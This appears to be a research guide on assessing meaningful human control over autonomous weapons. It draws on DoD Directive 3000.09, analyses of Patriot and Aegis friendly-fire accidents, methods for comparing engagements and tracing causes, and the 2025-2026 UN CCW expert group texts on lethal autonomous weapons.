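The US Department of Defense adds a policy review to the legal one. Its rules are in Directive 3000.09, which also requires weapons developers to respect the commander's intended time and area. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves senior officials to decide whether a new design does so. According to CNAS, it doesn't require a human in or on the loop. Lawfare points out that it only sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny and doesn't ban any type.

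The first step is to check whether the review applies, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal force against objects. Other autonomous weapons need approval both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, the weapon's sponsors must show that tests have succeeded, that trained operators can readily understand the controls, and that training and procedures are ready.

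The Dutch committee's lawyers advise a minister on whether a weapon is legal, while American officials using this procedure can refuse a weapon that is legal but too risky.

It is hard to tell how often weapons have undergone the senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that none had yet had to. The outlet reasoned that either no programme had met the criteria or any that did had received one of the deputy secretary's waivers for urgent cases. The first explanation is believable because the exemptions from review cover the Phalanx and similar defences, which made up most of the autonomous weapons America had in service. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving important terms unclear.

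A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon colleagues also believed, wrongly, that it prohibited autonomous weapons. If so, some programmes may have been cancelled because of a rule that did not exist, and a researcher who studied only the text would never find out why.

As of late 2026, it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline for updating the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, set that 90-day deadline and also requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. American law requires the Pentagon to notify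 Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so the staff of the armed services committees are good people to ask. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so even a published update might not contain all the rules.

In June a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write parts of the procedure into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, so the requirement could become law without enough testers to apply it.

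The Pentagon wants to speed up approvals for at least one class of weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that in November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of new guidance meant to reform the slow process of buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Anyone studying a weapon approved that month should check which copy its reviewers had.

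### What the Patriot crews lacked

A weapon is approved on the assumption that a trained crew will operate it. After Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the head of the US Army's air defence school asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the crews' performance. The laboratory's John Hawley led the work and later described it in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

Hawley found fault with both the design and the training. Developers had automated one function after another without working out what the crew could do with the rest, and crews had come to trust the machine without question. Training relied heavily on rote drills, which teach a crew to run a sequence quickly but give it little practice at deciding whether an odd radar track is really a missile. Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated, whatever its official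 mode.

Staffing made this worse. The officer at the console was often a lieutenant early in their career, and the army moved people to other jobs before they had built up much expertise. If each officer stays for two years and takes one year to become good at the job, about half the officers are still learning at any time. If learning takes 18 months, about three-quarters are. Officers could all be certified while many are still learning, so a researcher should ask for their months at the console and hours spent on ambiguous tracks.

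The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It reported that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. The army has since run an advanced course, known as Top Gun, for Patriot specialists. But Hawley's writings over the following decade suggest that it was easier to modify the equipment than to change how the army trained and assigned people.

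Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes air defence operators who have too little to do for long periods and then have to act within seconds. More practice can prepare them to act that quickly, but it cannot give them more time.

### Upkeep and incident reports

Control also depends on maintenance. A careful crew may still misjudge an aircraft because their launcher is out of alignment, as Iran said of the one used against Flight 752, or because a transponder has failed. Maintenance records show when technicians last checked these parts and how long known faults went unrepaired. They should also show which software each weapon was running, because two batteries in the same unit may have different versions, and a crew that moves between them may expect the wrong behaviour.

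The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so recording them could reveal faults before they cause a disaster. The repository's value would depend on whether crews report honestly. If a unit with many reports gets more inspections than a unit with none, crews will learn to keep quiet, and the most secretive units will look safest. One check is to compare the reports with the logs, which may contain aborted engagements that nobody reported.

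### What the logs would show

An engagement log records the time of each detection, classification, command and shot. Together with the mode settings, it shows whether a crew used automatic mode only in emergencies or left it on. If a gun spent 400 hours in automatic mode over three months, and warnings of attack covered only 30 of those hours, automatic mode was the crew's normal setting, even if the manual reserves it for emergencies.

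The log has to include every control that affects firing. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes how a Patriot crew in 2003 received an order to bring its launchers to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A log of only the spoken orders would include the order to prepare the launchers but none to fire them.

Override records show how often operators refused a target that the weapon proposed. A low number may mean that the crew missed errors or that the weapon made few, and trials of the weapon can help show which is more likely. Suppose trials suggest that 1% of proposed targets are wrong, and the crew is supposed to catch at least 60% of those errors. A crew that just meets that standard has a 0.6% chance of making a justified refusal on each proposed target, and a chance of 0.994<sup>600</sup>, or about 3%, of making none over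 600. A crew with no refusals after that many is probably missing more errors than it should, unless the weapon is making fewer errors in service than it did in trials.

After-action reviews also record what the unit thought had happened and what it decided to change. They are most useful when read alongside the log. If the unit wrote that the operator "monitored the engagement" and the log shows no keystroke until after the shot, the researcher can ask in the next interview what the monitoring involved.

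### Getting hold of the evidence

Outsiders rarely see such records, but Watts described a precedent for disclosure in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023. The United States once briefed other governments on its land-based defence against rockets and mortars, explaining what the system automated and what its operators did.

A request for the log of a recent combat engagement will almost certainly fail. Requests for less sensitive information, such as a training syllabus, a blank launch checklist or the minimum hours for certification, have a better chance. Counts can also be easier to get than the records behind them. A ministry that won't release its override records might still say how many refusals it recorded in a year. A reply that it doesn't keep count is also useful information.

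Auditors, inspectors general and parliamentary committees with security clearance can look at the originals. A researcher can suggest figures for them to collect, such as the hours a weapon spent in automatic mode without a warning of attack, or the share of missions that used the widest search area. They could publish these figures without revealing a weapon's range or weaknesses.

Schipper's mix of roles is worth copying in interviews, because a lawyer, an engineer and a commander will each know about a different gap. A simple test is to ask each of them who checks that the search area is clear of civilians. If the lawyer thinks the planners do it, and the planners think the crew does, the check may not be happening at all.

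Bode also leads AutoPractices, a project at the University of Southern Denmark that works with practitioners to develop guidance on preserving human agency when people use military AI. Such collaboration can reveal undocumented habits. But people who volunteer for it may be more careful than their colleagues, and their accounts still need checking against logs or observed exercises.

### Can early decisions count as control?

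Some governments think control can be spread over a weapon's whole life. British policy, which Watts quotes, opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". In 2019, CCW members agreed that human-machine interaction could take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life.

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco argues for this view in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In her example, a drone finds enemy fighters in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks for permission to strike, but the operator hesitates. With one second left, the drone fires anyway and kills six civilians. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control. Developers had set the limits on what the drone could do, and a planner had authorised strikes in remote areas. Designers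 also influence the operator's judgement, because an operator may respond differently to a screen that shows a 95% chance of an enemy than to one that shows a 5% chance of a civilian.

The example is a good reason to investigate designers. Somebody built a drone that would attack unless told not to, and a different default would have prevented the strike. Trabucco is careful not to claim that decisions at all the stages add up to meaningful control.

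Critics reply that early decisions cannot replace judgement at the time of use. Bode's studies of air defence crews support this view. The ICRC also demands that users judge every possible strike when they activate a weapon, so they can rely little on a decision a developer made years earlier. A life-cycle approach can weaken control if each person assumes that someone else has done the checking. Planners may accept wide limits because a weapon passed review, when the reviewers approved it expecting planners to limit its use.

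Much of the disagreement is about when the relevant facts become known. Engineers can establish years ahead that a munition homes in on one type of military radar and ignores airport radars, so nobody needs to decide that again during an attack. But they can't know whether an ambulance will be parked beside the radar at the time. Designers and planners can deal with that risk by keeping the weapon away from places where ambulances go, or by making it stop when it loses contact with its operator. If they do neither, someone has to check for ambulances before the strike.

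A researcher can apply this to the records of a real mission by listing the facts that made the strike lawful and, for each one, the earliest time anyone could have known it and the last time anyone checked it. In the radar mission, the test report may settle the type of target even if the report is three years old, but the photograph from Monday morning cannot show who was beside the radar on Tuesday afternoon.

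## Judging which parameters and processes sustain control

A parameter or process sustains control only if, without it, people would have been less able to determine, foresee, limit or stop the force. If the orders for fifty missions without a wrong strike all contain a time limit, the limit may have kept the weapon under control, or it may be a standard line that also appears in the orders for missions that went wrong. Researchers cannot rerun a real engagement with one thing changed, so they have to infer the effect of a parameter or process by comparing engagements and looking for traces of cause and effect within each one.

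Wrong strikes are the easiest outcome to compare, but their absence does not prove that people controlled the weapon. It may have avoided a wrong strike by luck, or because it never fired. Researchers should therefore record separately whether people could have stopped the weapon.

### Necessary, sufficient or useful only in combination

A condition is necessary if control always fails without it, and sufficient if control always holds with it. One clear counterexample refutes either claim. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having accurate height data, so accurate data are not sufficient. The CAPTOR mine works unsupervised, which suggests that live supervision is not necessary, at least if limits set in advance count as control.

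Many control measures work only in combination. An abort button works only if the radio link is working and an operator is watching and has time to press it. If most crews in a study lack that time, weapons with the button will do hardly better than weapons without it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the button is useless.

Causes of accidents combine in the same way. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* calls automation "likely sufficient on its own" to have caused the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, but adds that other systems might have prevented the loss if they had not failed. Strictly, these two claims contradict each other. If the accident would not have happened without the failure of the Tornado's transponder, automation was only one part of a sufficient combination, and fixing either part might have saved the aircraft.

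### Why accidents alone mislead

Suppose 9 of a weapon's 12 accidents happened in automatic mode. If crews used that mode in 75% of engagements, these numbers don't show that it is more dangerous than manual mode. With 1,200 engagements, there would be 9 accidents in 900 automatic engagements and 3 in 300 manual ones, a rate of 1% in both modes. If crews had used automatic mode only half the time, the rates would be 1.5% and 0.5%, and automatic mode would look three times as dangerous. If they had used it 90% of the time, it would look safer than manual mode.

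Even the right totals can be misleading, because crews tend to switch to automatic mode when they are under heavy attack. The invented figures below again include 12 accidents, 9 of them in automatic mode.

| Situation | Automatic mode | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack | 8 accidents in 400 engagements (2%) | 1 in 50 (2%) |
| Quiet period | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 2 in 400 (0.5%) |
| Total | 9 in 600 (1.5%) | 3 in 450 (0.7%) |

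Automatic mode has more than twice the accident rate of manual mode overall, but the rates are identical within each situation. The overall difference arises entirely because crews use the two modes in different situations.

The error rate also depends on the total used to calculate it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. Brookings cites a count of 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, compared with nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although many of those flights never came near a Patriot. A commander deciding whether to trust a launch would want the rate per engagement, and a pilot worried about flying nearby would want the rate per sortie, but neither rate shows whether automation caused the losses.

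### Finding something to compare

The best remedy is to study uneventful engagements as closely as accidents. For each accident, a researcher could pick four engagements that involved the same type of weapon, a similar threat and similar traffic but ended without a wrong strike. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should fill in the coding sheets. If crews lacked a second source of information in 10 of 12 accidents and in 40 of 48 uneventful engagements, the lack doesn't explain the accidents, because the share is the same. If they lacked it in only 12 of the 48, the lack may well have contributed to the accidents.

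Near misses are useful because they show both an error and what stopped it, but they are evidence of control only if the people responsible for the weapon stopped the error. On 25 March 2003, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it. The Patriot's crew did not save the F-16, so this near miss is not evidence that they had control of the weapon.

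A change of procedure allows a before-and-after comparison. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the air force's controlling authority before each engagement. Bode and Watts quote Hawley's judgement that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a request. A later period without friendly fire might reflect fewer launches rather than better decisions. If the true error rate were still 18%, crews would need about 15 launches without a mistake before luck became an unlikely explanation. Crews also began to receive slightly longer training, so even that record would not show whether the permission rule or the training had helped. Introducing the rule in half the batteries first would have made the comparison much more informative.

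Researchers can also compare similar weapons that people use differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis, two weapons with similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. The navy preferred human decisions and had several sailors help identify each radar track, even when Aegis could do it alone. Both weapons have killed people by mistake, so neither approach guarantees control.

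This comparison cannot show which approach is safer. The accidents happened fifteen years apart, one at sea and two on land, and the comparison omits the number of uneventful engagements. CSET's evidence of the navy's attitude also includes a 1991 training manual, published three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The navy may have written the manual differently because of that accident.

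### Testing an explanation within one case

When no suitable cases exist to compare, process tracing can help. This method checks whether the events inside a single case fit a proposed cause. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests. In a *hoop test*, the claim fails if the evidence is missing, but finding the evidence does not prove the claim. In a *smoking-gun test*, finding the evidence all but proves the claim, but failing to find it does not refute it. In a *doubly decisive* test, finding the evidence all but proves the claim, and failing to find it refutes it. In a *straw-in-the-wind* test, the result makes the claim only slightly more or less likely.

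When a weapon has held fire, a researcher may want to know whether the operator's refusal prevented a wrong strike or the weapon would have held fire anyway. The researcher starts by giving each explanation a probability of 50%, then estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under both. If a piece of evidence has probability *a* under the first explanation and *b* under the second, finding it changes the first explanation's probability from 50% to *a*/(*a* + *b*).

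| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | If the claim is false | Probability of the claim if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows a refusal before the weapon's deadline (hoop) | 98% | 40% | 71% | 3% |
| A recording has the operator naming the error before refusing (smoking gun) | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |

The percentages are invented, and in practice they would be rough estimates, but writing them down lets two researchers see where they disagree. Bennett explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that the four tests already draw informally on this kind of probabilistic reasoning.

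Secrecy weakens a hoop test. If the armed force releases only half its logs, chosen at random, the chance of finding the refusal drops to 49% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. If the refusal isn't found, the probability that the claim is true is then 39%, compared with 3% with the full logs.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier also warns that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. One may contain another, or both may have contributed. This applies to the three claims below, which people often present as alternatives.

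### Is human-machine interaction decisive?

Bode and Watts accept that limits on the weapon and its surroundings matter, but call human-machine interaction "the decisive element". Part of their argument is conceptual. They say that interaction concerns control at the moment of use, whereas people exercise other kinds of control earlier. If meaningful control means deliberating about a specific target at that moment, interaction is decisive by definition, and counting wrong strikes could not disprove the claim. It can be tested only if it means that better interaction prevents more wrong strikes than anything else does.

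Their accident studies are good evidence that poor human-machine interaction contributes to failures. For that claim to hold, the failures had to show such problems, and they mostly did. But the researchers chose the four systems because they had failed. They also argue that short decision times and poor understanding are typical of air defence. If so, these conditions were also present in most uneventful engagements, and cannot alone explain why a few ended in disaster.

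Experiments with operators are stronger evidence that interaction affects how many errors people catch. But they do not compare that effect with that of a smaller search area or a narrower target profile.

The main rival explanation is early software design. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to contractors who got too little advice from the people who would use their systems. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an Aegis engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis entered service without one, so operators had to compare heights in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

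Hindsight may have shaped Jaffe's memories. It is less likely to have shaped a congressional watchdog's report on weak testing of Aegis, because the interviews for that report ended in March 1988, before the shootdown. Ding also notes that the navy's official inquiry never mentions the company that developed Aegis, which shows what the investigators focused on but not what caused the accident.

Ding's explanation is compatible with Bode and Watts's, since bad design causes harm largely through bad interaction, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. Researchers could run the same simulated approach with two groups of crews, one with Jaffe's display and one without. If the crews with the display reported the climb correctly far more often, that would be strong evidence for redesigning the console.

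### Do tight limits do most of the work?

It is clearest how limits on target, place and time reduce wrong strikes, and evaluators can estimate the effect for a particular weapon from range trials and traffic counts. The evidence that tighter limits reduce wrong strikes is therefore fairly strong, even without data from many real engagements.

Bode and Watts object that air defences already operate within controlled parameters and surroundings, and still fail. The Patriot's limits in 2003 were not tight, however. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, and many allied aircraft were in the sky. Supporters of limits need to say beforehand what counts as tight, for example an expected 0.05 wrong strikes per mission. Otherwise they could call any limit "loose" after it fails, and no failure could count against their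 view.

Weapons used under tight limits may also have a good record for other reasons. Armed forces often set such limits for weapons at sea, where there are fewer civilians and crews may have better radars. A researcher would need to compare missions in similar places, with similar crews, where only the limits differed.

It is harder to show that one parameter or process accounts for most of the control. Suppose a weapon makes 20 wrong strikes per 100 missions with loose limits and a poorly equipped crew. Tight limits reduce wrong strikes by 80% and a well-equipped crew reduces them by 60%, and each percentage is the same whether or not the other measure is in place.

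| | Poorly equipped crew | Well-equipped crew |
|---|---|---|
| Loose limits | 20 | 8 |
| Tight limits | 4 | 1.6 |

Tightening the limits and improving the crew's equipment together prevent 18.4 wrong strikes. If the armed force tightens the limits first, that step prevents 16 of them, or 87%. If it improves the equipment first, tightening the limits afterwards prevents only 6.4, or 35%. The share of prevented strikes credited to the limits therefore depends on what is already in place, and so does whether they can be called "decisive". It makes more sense to ask which measure would prevent more wrong strikes next, for a particular weapon in its present condition.

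### Can training make up for poor design?

Much of the evidence on this claim shows only that poor training is dangerous. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the army's study of the Patriot accidents, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", according to Breaking Defense. His description does not show that a well-trained crew would have overcome the machine's faults.

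The study's findings about design faults are more credible because it began with a concern about crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews, and that the team spent months in 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching training and operations. According to Ding, the team later examined 20 years of Patriot development and warned against putting too much blame on operators.

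Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had little time or information. That may be too pessimistic in the Tornado case. The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have corrected itself if the crew had waited, and training could teach crews to wait. But if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the crew.

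Another Patriot failure shows when a procedure can compensate for a design flaw. In 1991 a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran caused a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An order to restart it at fixed intervals would probably have been enough, because the fault was known, the remedy was simple and crews could apply it before an attack. None of these conditions holds for a tank's active protection system that fires within milliseconds, so training cannot make up for every design.

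Even highly trained people can fail to control an automated system. CSET describes how the pilots of Air France Flight 447 stalled their aircraft in 2009 amid a flood of alerts, even though the computer was announcing a stall. Poor design is one explanation, but CSET also reports concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills. Better training might have addressed that, so the case does not cleanly separate the effects of design from those of training.

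The USS Gettysburg accident is just as difficult to interpret. Besides the lack of integrated training, Janes reports that the official findings included a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members speaking up when they see a mistake. Task & Purpose adds that the ship's identification equipment had defects. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* mentions the stress of an enemy response that came earlier than the crew expected. These problems were all present that night, so this accident alone cannot show how much integrated training would have helped.

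A fair test would put trained and untrained crews on both a good console and a bad one. The army has some of what such a test needs. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop module built and validated to improve less experienced crews' decisions. Better decisions on a desktop are encouraging, but they do not show that crews would make fewer wrong engagements in war. Earlier training tests, which followed the 2003 accidents, did not go ahead as planned and never led to significant changes, according to Bode and Watts.

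### Missing records, few cases and new versions

Armed forces choose which records to release, so researchers should calculate how much the missing records could change their results. Suppose a ministry releases records of 40 out of 100 engagements, and 2 of the 40 were wrong strikes. The true rate of wrong strikes could be anywhere from 2% to 62%, because any number of the other 60 could also have been wrong. If the ministry also confirms that there were no more than 5 wrong strikes in total, the range narrows to between 2% and 5%, even if it releases no more records.

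Official wording can also make cases hard to find. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the American military blamed the loss of an F-16 in December on "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft but would not call it friendly fire. A search of official statements for "friendly fire" would miss this case.

Early reports can put a case in the wrong category. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti "air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. A researcher who had counted the losses as failures of ground-based missiles would have had to remove them from that count. They may still be useful as a comparison, because they suggest how often people misidentify aircraft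 when no autonomous weapon is involved.

With few cases, one decision about what to count can change the result. Ding gives the Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as 25%, three of 12 engagements, because he includes the F-16 that destroyed a battery. Without it, the rate is two of 11, or 18%. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Even if the 11 engagements were independent, two errors would be reasonably compatible with true rates from about 2% to 52%.

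Weapons also change after a study. The military has since upgraded the Patriot's software and adjusted its displays, so a finding about how the system classified aircraft in 2003 may no longer hold. Findings about what a person can read and understand in ten seconds should last longer, unless the adjusted displays give that person less to read.

### From air defence to drones that hunt on land

The Patriot's history shows that a lesson from one war can be wrong for the next. After the 1991 Gulf War, official statistics credited it with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the figure below 9%. The official count had included any Scud that a Patriot exploded close enough to, whether or not the Scud was destroyed. According to Bode and Watts, the publicised success encouraged the army to use automatic mode again in 2003,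 when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Even if the 79% figure had been correct, it would not have shown that the Patriot could tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles.

Loitering munitions used against land targets differ from air defences much more than one war differs from the next. Bode and Watts emphasise that loitering munitions move, cover more ground for longer, and in some cases attack people or operate in towns. An operator can check an airliner's transponder, timetable and flight path, but a farmer's lorry usually has none of these. Findings about identification equipment in air defences therefore have little bearing on these munitions.

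The mechanism carries over if the drone has a similar one. Operators who see only the machine's own evidence will probably struggle to find its errors, whether that evidence is a radar track or a picture of a lorry. Time pressure may be weaker because a circling drone can give its operator several minutes, though the operator has none once jamming cuts the link. The calculation using area and duration works on land as it does at sea, but researchers have to measure traffic and error rates again on land.

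Bode finds a similar decline in the quality of control in air defences, loitering munitions and software that supports targeting decisions. That makes a common mechanism more plausible, but the three findings are not independent, because the same researcher and close colleagues applied similar ideas to each. For loitering munitions, they recommend that a person assess each target directly, and that there be limits on area, duration and type of target. These recommendations are easier to defend than a ranking of measures.

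### Grading a finding

Each grade should apply to one precisely worded claim.

| Grade | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | A comparison with uneventful use, supporting traces in real cases, and tests that the main rivals failed | None of the three claims |
| Moderate | A well-understood mechanism or a controlled experiment, and real cases that fit; a serious rival may remain | Tighter limits reduce wrong strikes; poor interaction lets machine errors through |
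| Low | Real cases that fit, but no adequate comparison | Interaction matters more than anything else; limits do most of the work |
| Rejected | A clear counterexample or a failed hoop test | Training can make up for any design |

A grade, like a coding sheet, covers one version of a weapon in one mode and setting. A finding drops one grade if the weapon has since changed in a way that could affect the result, and another if someone applies the finding to a different type of weapon without new tests. More accidents of the same kind raise the grade only if they come with uneventful engagements to compare them with. The researcher should write beside each grade the piece of evidence most likely to change it, such as a year of override logs or a trial with the drone's real operators.

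## Turning findings into legal and ethical standards

To turn findings about human control into rules, lawmakers and commanders have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They cannot determine this from trials or logs, which only show how a weapon and its crew behave. They also have to choose whether to set a fixed limit, state a standard for people to judge in context, require a procedure, or ban a weapon or a use of it.

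### One finding, four rules

While a weapon searches an area, its users' information about that area goes out of date, and the risk of a wrong strike grows as civilians arrive. The table lists four hypothetical rules, based on this finding, for a weapon that hunts vehicles on land.

| Form | Draft rule | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The weapon must not strike more than 30 minutes after a person last observed the area. | Crews can program it, and inspectors can check it in the log | It ignores how busy the area is |
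| Standard judged in context | Commanders may let the weapon search only while they can reasonably foresee which civilians it might meet. | It fits a desert as well as a town | Honest commanders may disagree, and breaches are hard to prove |
| Required procedure | Before activation, a named officer must record the last observation, estimate civilian arrivals and set an end time. | It leaves evidence and makes someone consider the question | A careless officer can simply fill in the form |
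| Ban | Nobody may use the weapon where civilian vehicles are present or could arrive. | It leaves little to judge under pressure | It rules out some uses that would have been safe |

A fixed limit on search time is the easiest to enforce, but the same limit allows far more wrong strikes in some places than in others. Suppose the area is empty when someone last looks, and the weapon mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets. In a desert where one vehicle arrives every ten hours, a 30-minute search leads to an average of 0.001 wrong strikes. Near a town where 60 arrive every hour, the same search leads to an average of 0.6, which means a 45% chance of at least one. A treaty could instead cap the expected number of wrong strikes per search at 0.05, which would allow 25 hours in the desert and two and a half minutes near the town. But the user would then supply the error rate and the traffic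 estimate, and optimistic figures would allow a longer search.

Makers can also design weapons to get around a numerical limit. The Convention on Cluster Munitions limits one of its exemptions to weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, so a bomb with nine can qualify wherever an air force drops it.

Humanitarian law relies heavily on standards such as proportionality because nobody can list every situation in advance. These standards are difficult to apply when an inquiry later has to decide whether a commander's judgement was reasonable. Researchers could estimate how much guidance a standard gives by showing many commanders the same scenario. If the commanders split evenly on whether to launch, the standard gives very little guidance. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops for delegates at the September 2026 talks that used realistic scenarios and legal questions, and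 researchers could use the same material for this test.

Procedures are a good way to apply findings about how people behave. If crews catch more errors when they have a second source of information, a state can require one, along with drills that use planted errors to test whether it helps. But people can follow a procedure without thinking, as Israeli officers reportedly did with the Lavender targeting system.

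A ban needs either the most evidence or the strongest moral argument. The evidence would have to show that no practical combination of limits and training keeps people in control, or that forces predictably abandon the limits in combat. In 1995, CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently because they objected to the injury itself, without waiting for evidence of that kind.

### The UN draft of December 2025

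In 2023 CCW states asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the group's Dutch chair developed a draft, the "rolling text", from 2024. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

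The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, contained bans, a standard, procedures and limits for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It would have banned using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The procedures included legal reviews, realistic tests, training, incident investigations and measures against automation bias. States were also supposed to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, but the draft set no figures for these limits.

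Its central standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term *context-appropriate* left the main disagreement open. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation at which the chair asked whether people must always exercise direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or can sometimes exercise it beforehand. The frameworks disagreed about the CAPTOR mine over the same question.

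In Human Rights Watch's statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty nonetheless called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework.

### How the adopted report describes the weapons

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed that they "stop the clock", and according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

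Paragraph 25 sets out which weapons the report covers. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that could identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The adopted version requires only that the components be "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording is looser. The old wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery if the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send data to one, and states might then have to review the sensor's legality.

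In den Bosch maintained that the two versions mean the same thing. Even if he is right, a coding sheet should cover the whole network, because the computer that classifies a target may be far from the launcher that fires at it.

The new paragraph also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", whereas the December draft expressly included weapons used only to damage objects. The change seems to narrow the scope considerably, though less so on the reading that in den Bosch gave at the 4 September meeting. According to a United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, so a weapon that could kill when engaging a target is covered even when its users aim it at an empty radar station, whatever its main purpose. The Phalanx would then qualify, since it can fire at crewed boats.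 A tank's active protection system is a harder case, because it fires only at incoming projectiles, though its fragments could kill someone nearby.

He also explained that people planning an attack have chosen a "specific group of targets" if they have picked out a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, such as a type of tank, and the weapon decides which tanks to strike, the weapon remains within the characterisation. This matches the distinction between terminal guidance and search that researchers need for drones in Ukraine. Like the American directive, his explanation does not settle what happens when a formation scatters.

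### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December draft required human judgement and control. Speakers at the September meetings called the adopted standard "control and human judgement". 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean news magazine article, describes the word order as one of the session's sharpest disputes and names the United States among the states behind the change. Portugal, Pakistan and others objected that "control", once separated from "human", could mean control by a machine.

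Pakistan explained in 2025 why "judgement" and "control" both matter. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping the attack. An operator with an excellent display but a broken abort command can judge that an attack should stop but cannot stop it. If the abort command works but the operator sees only what the weapon's sensors show, the operator has control but little basis for judgement.

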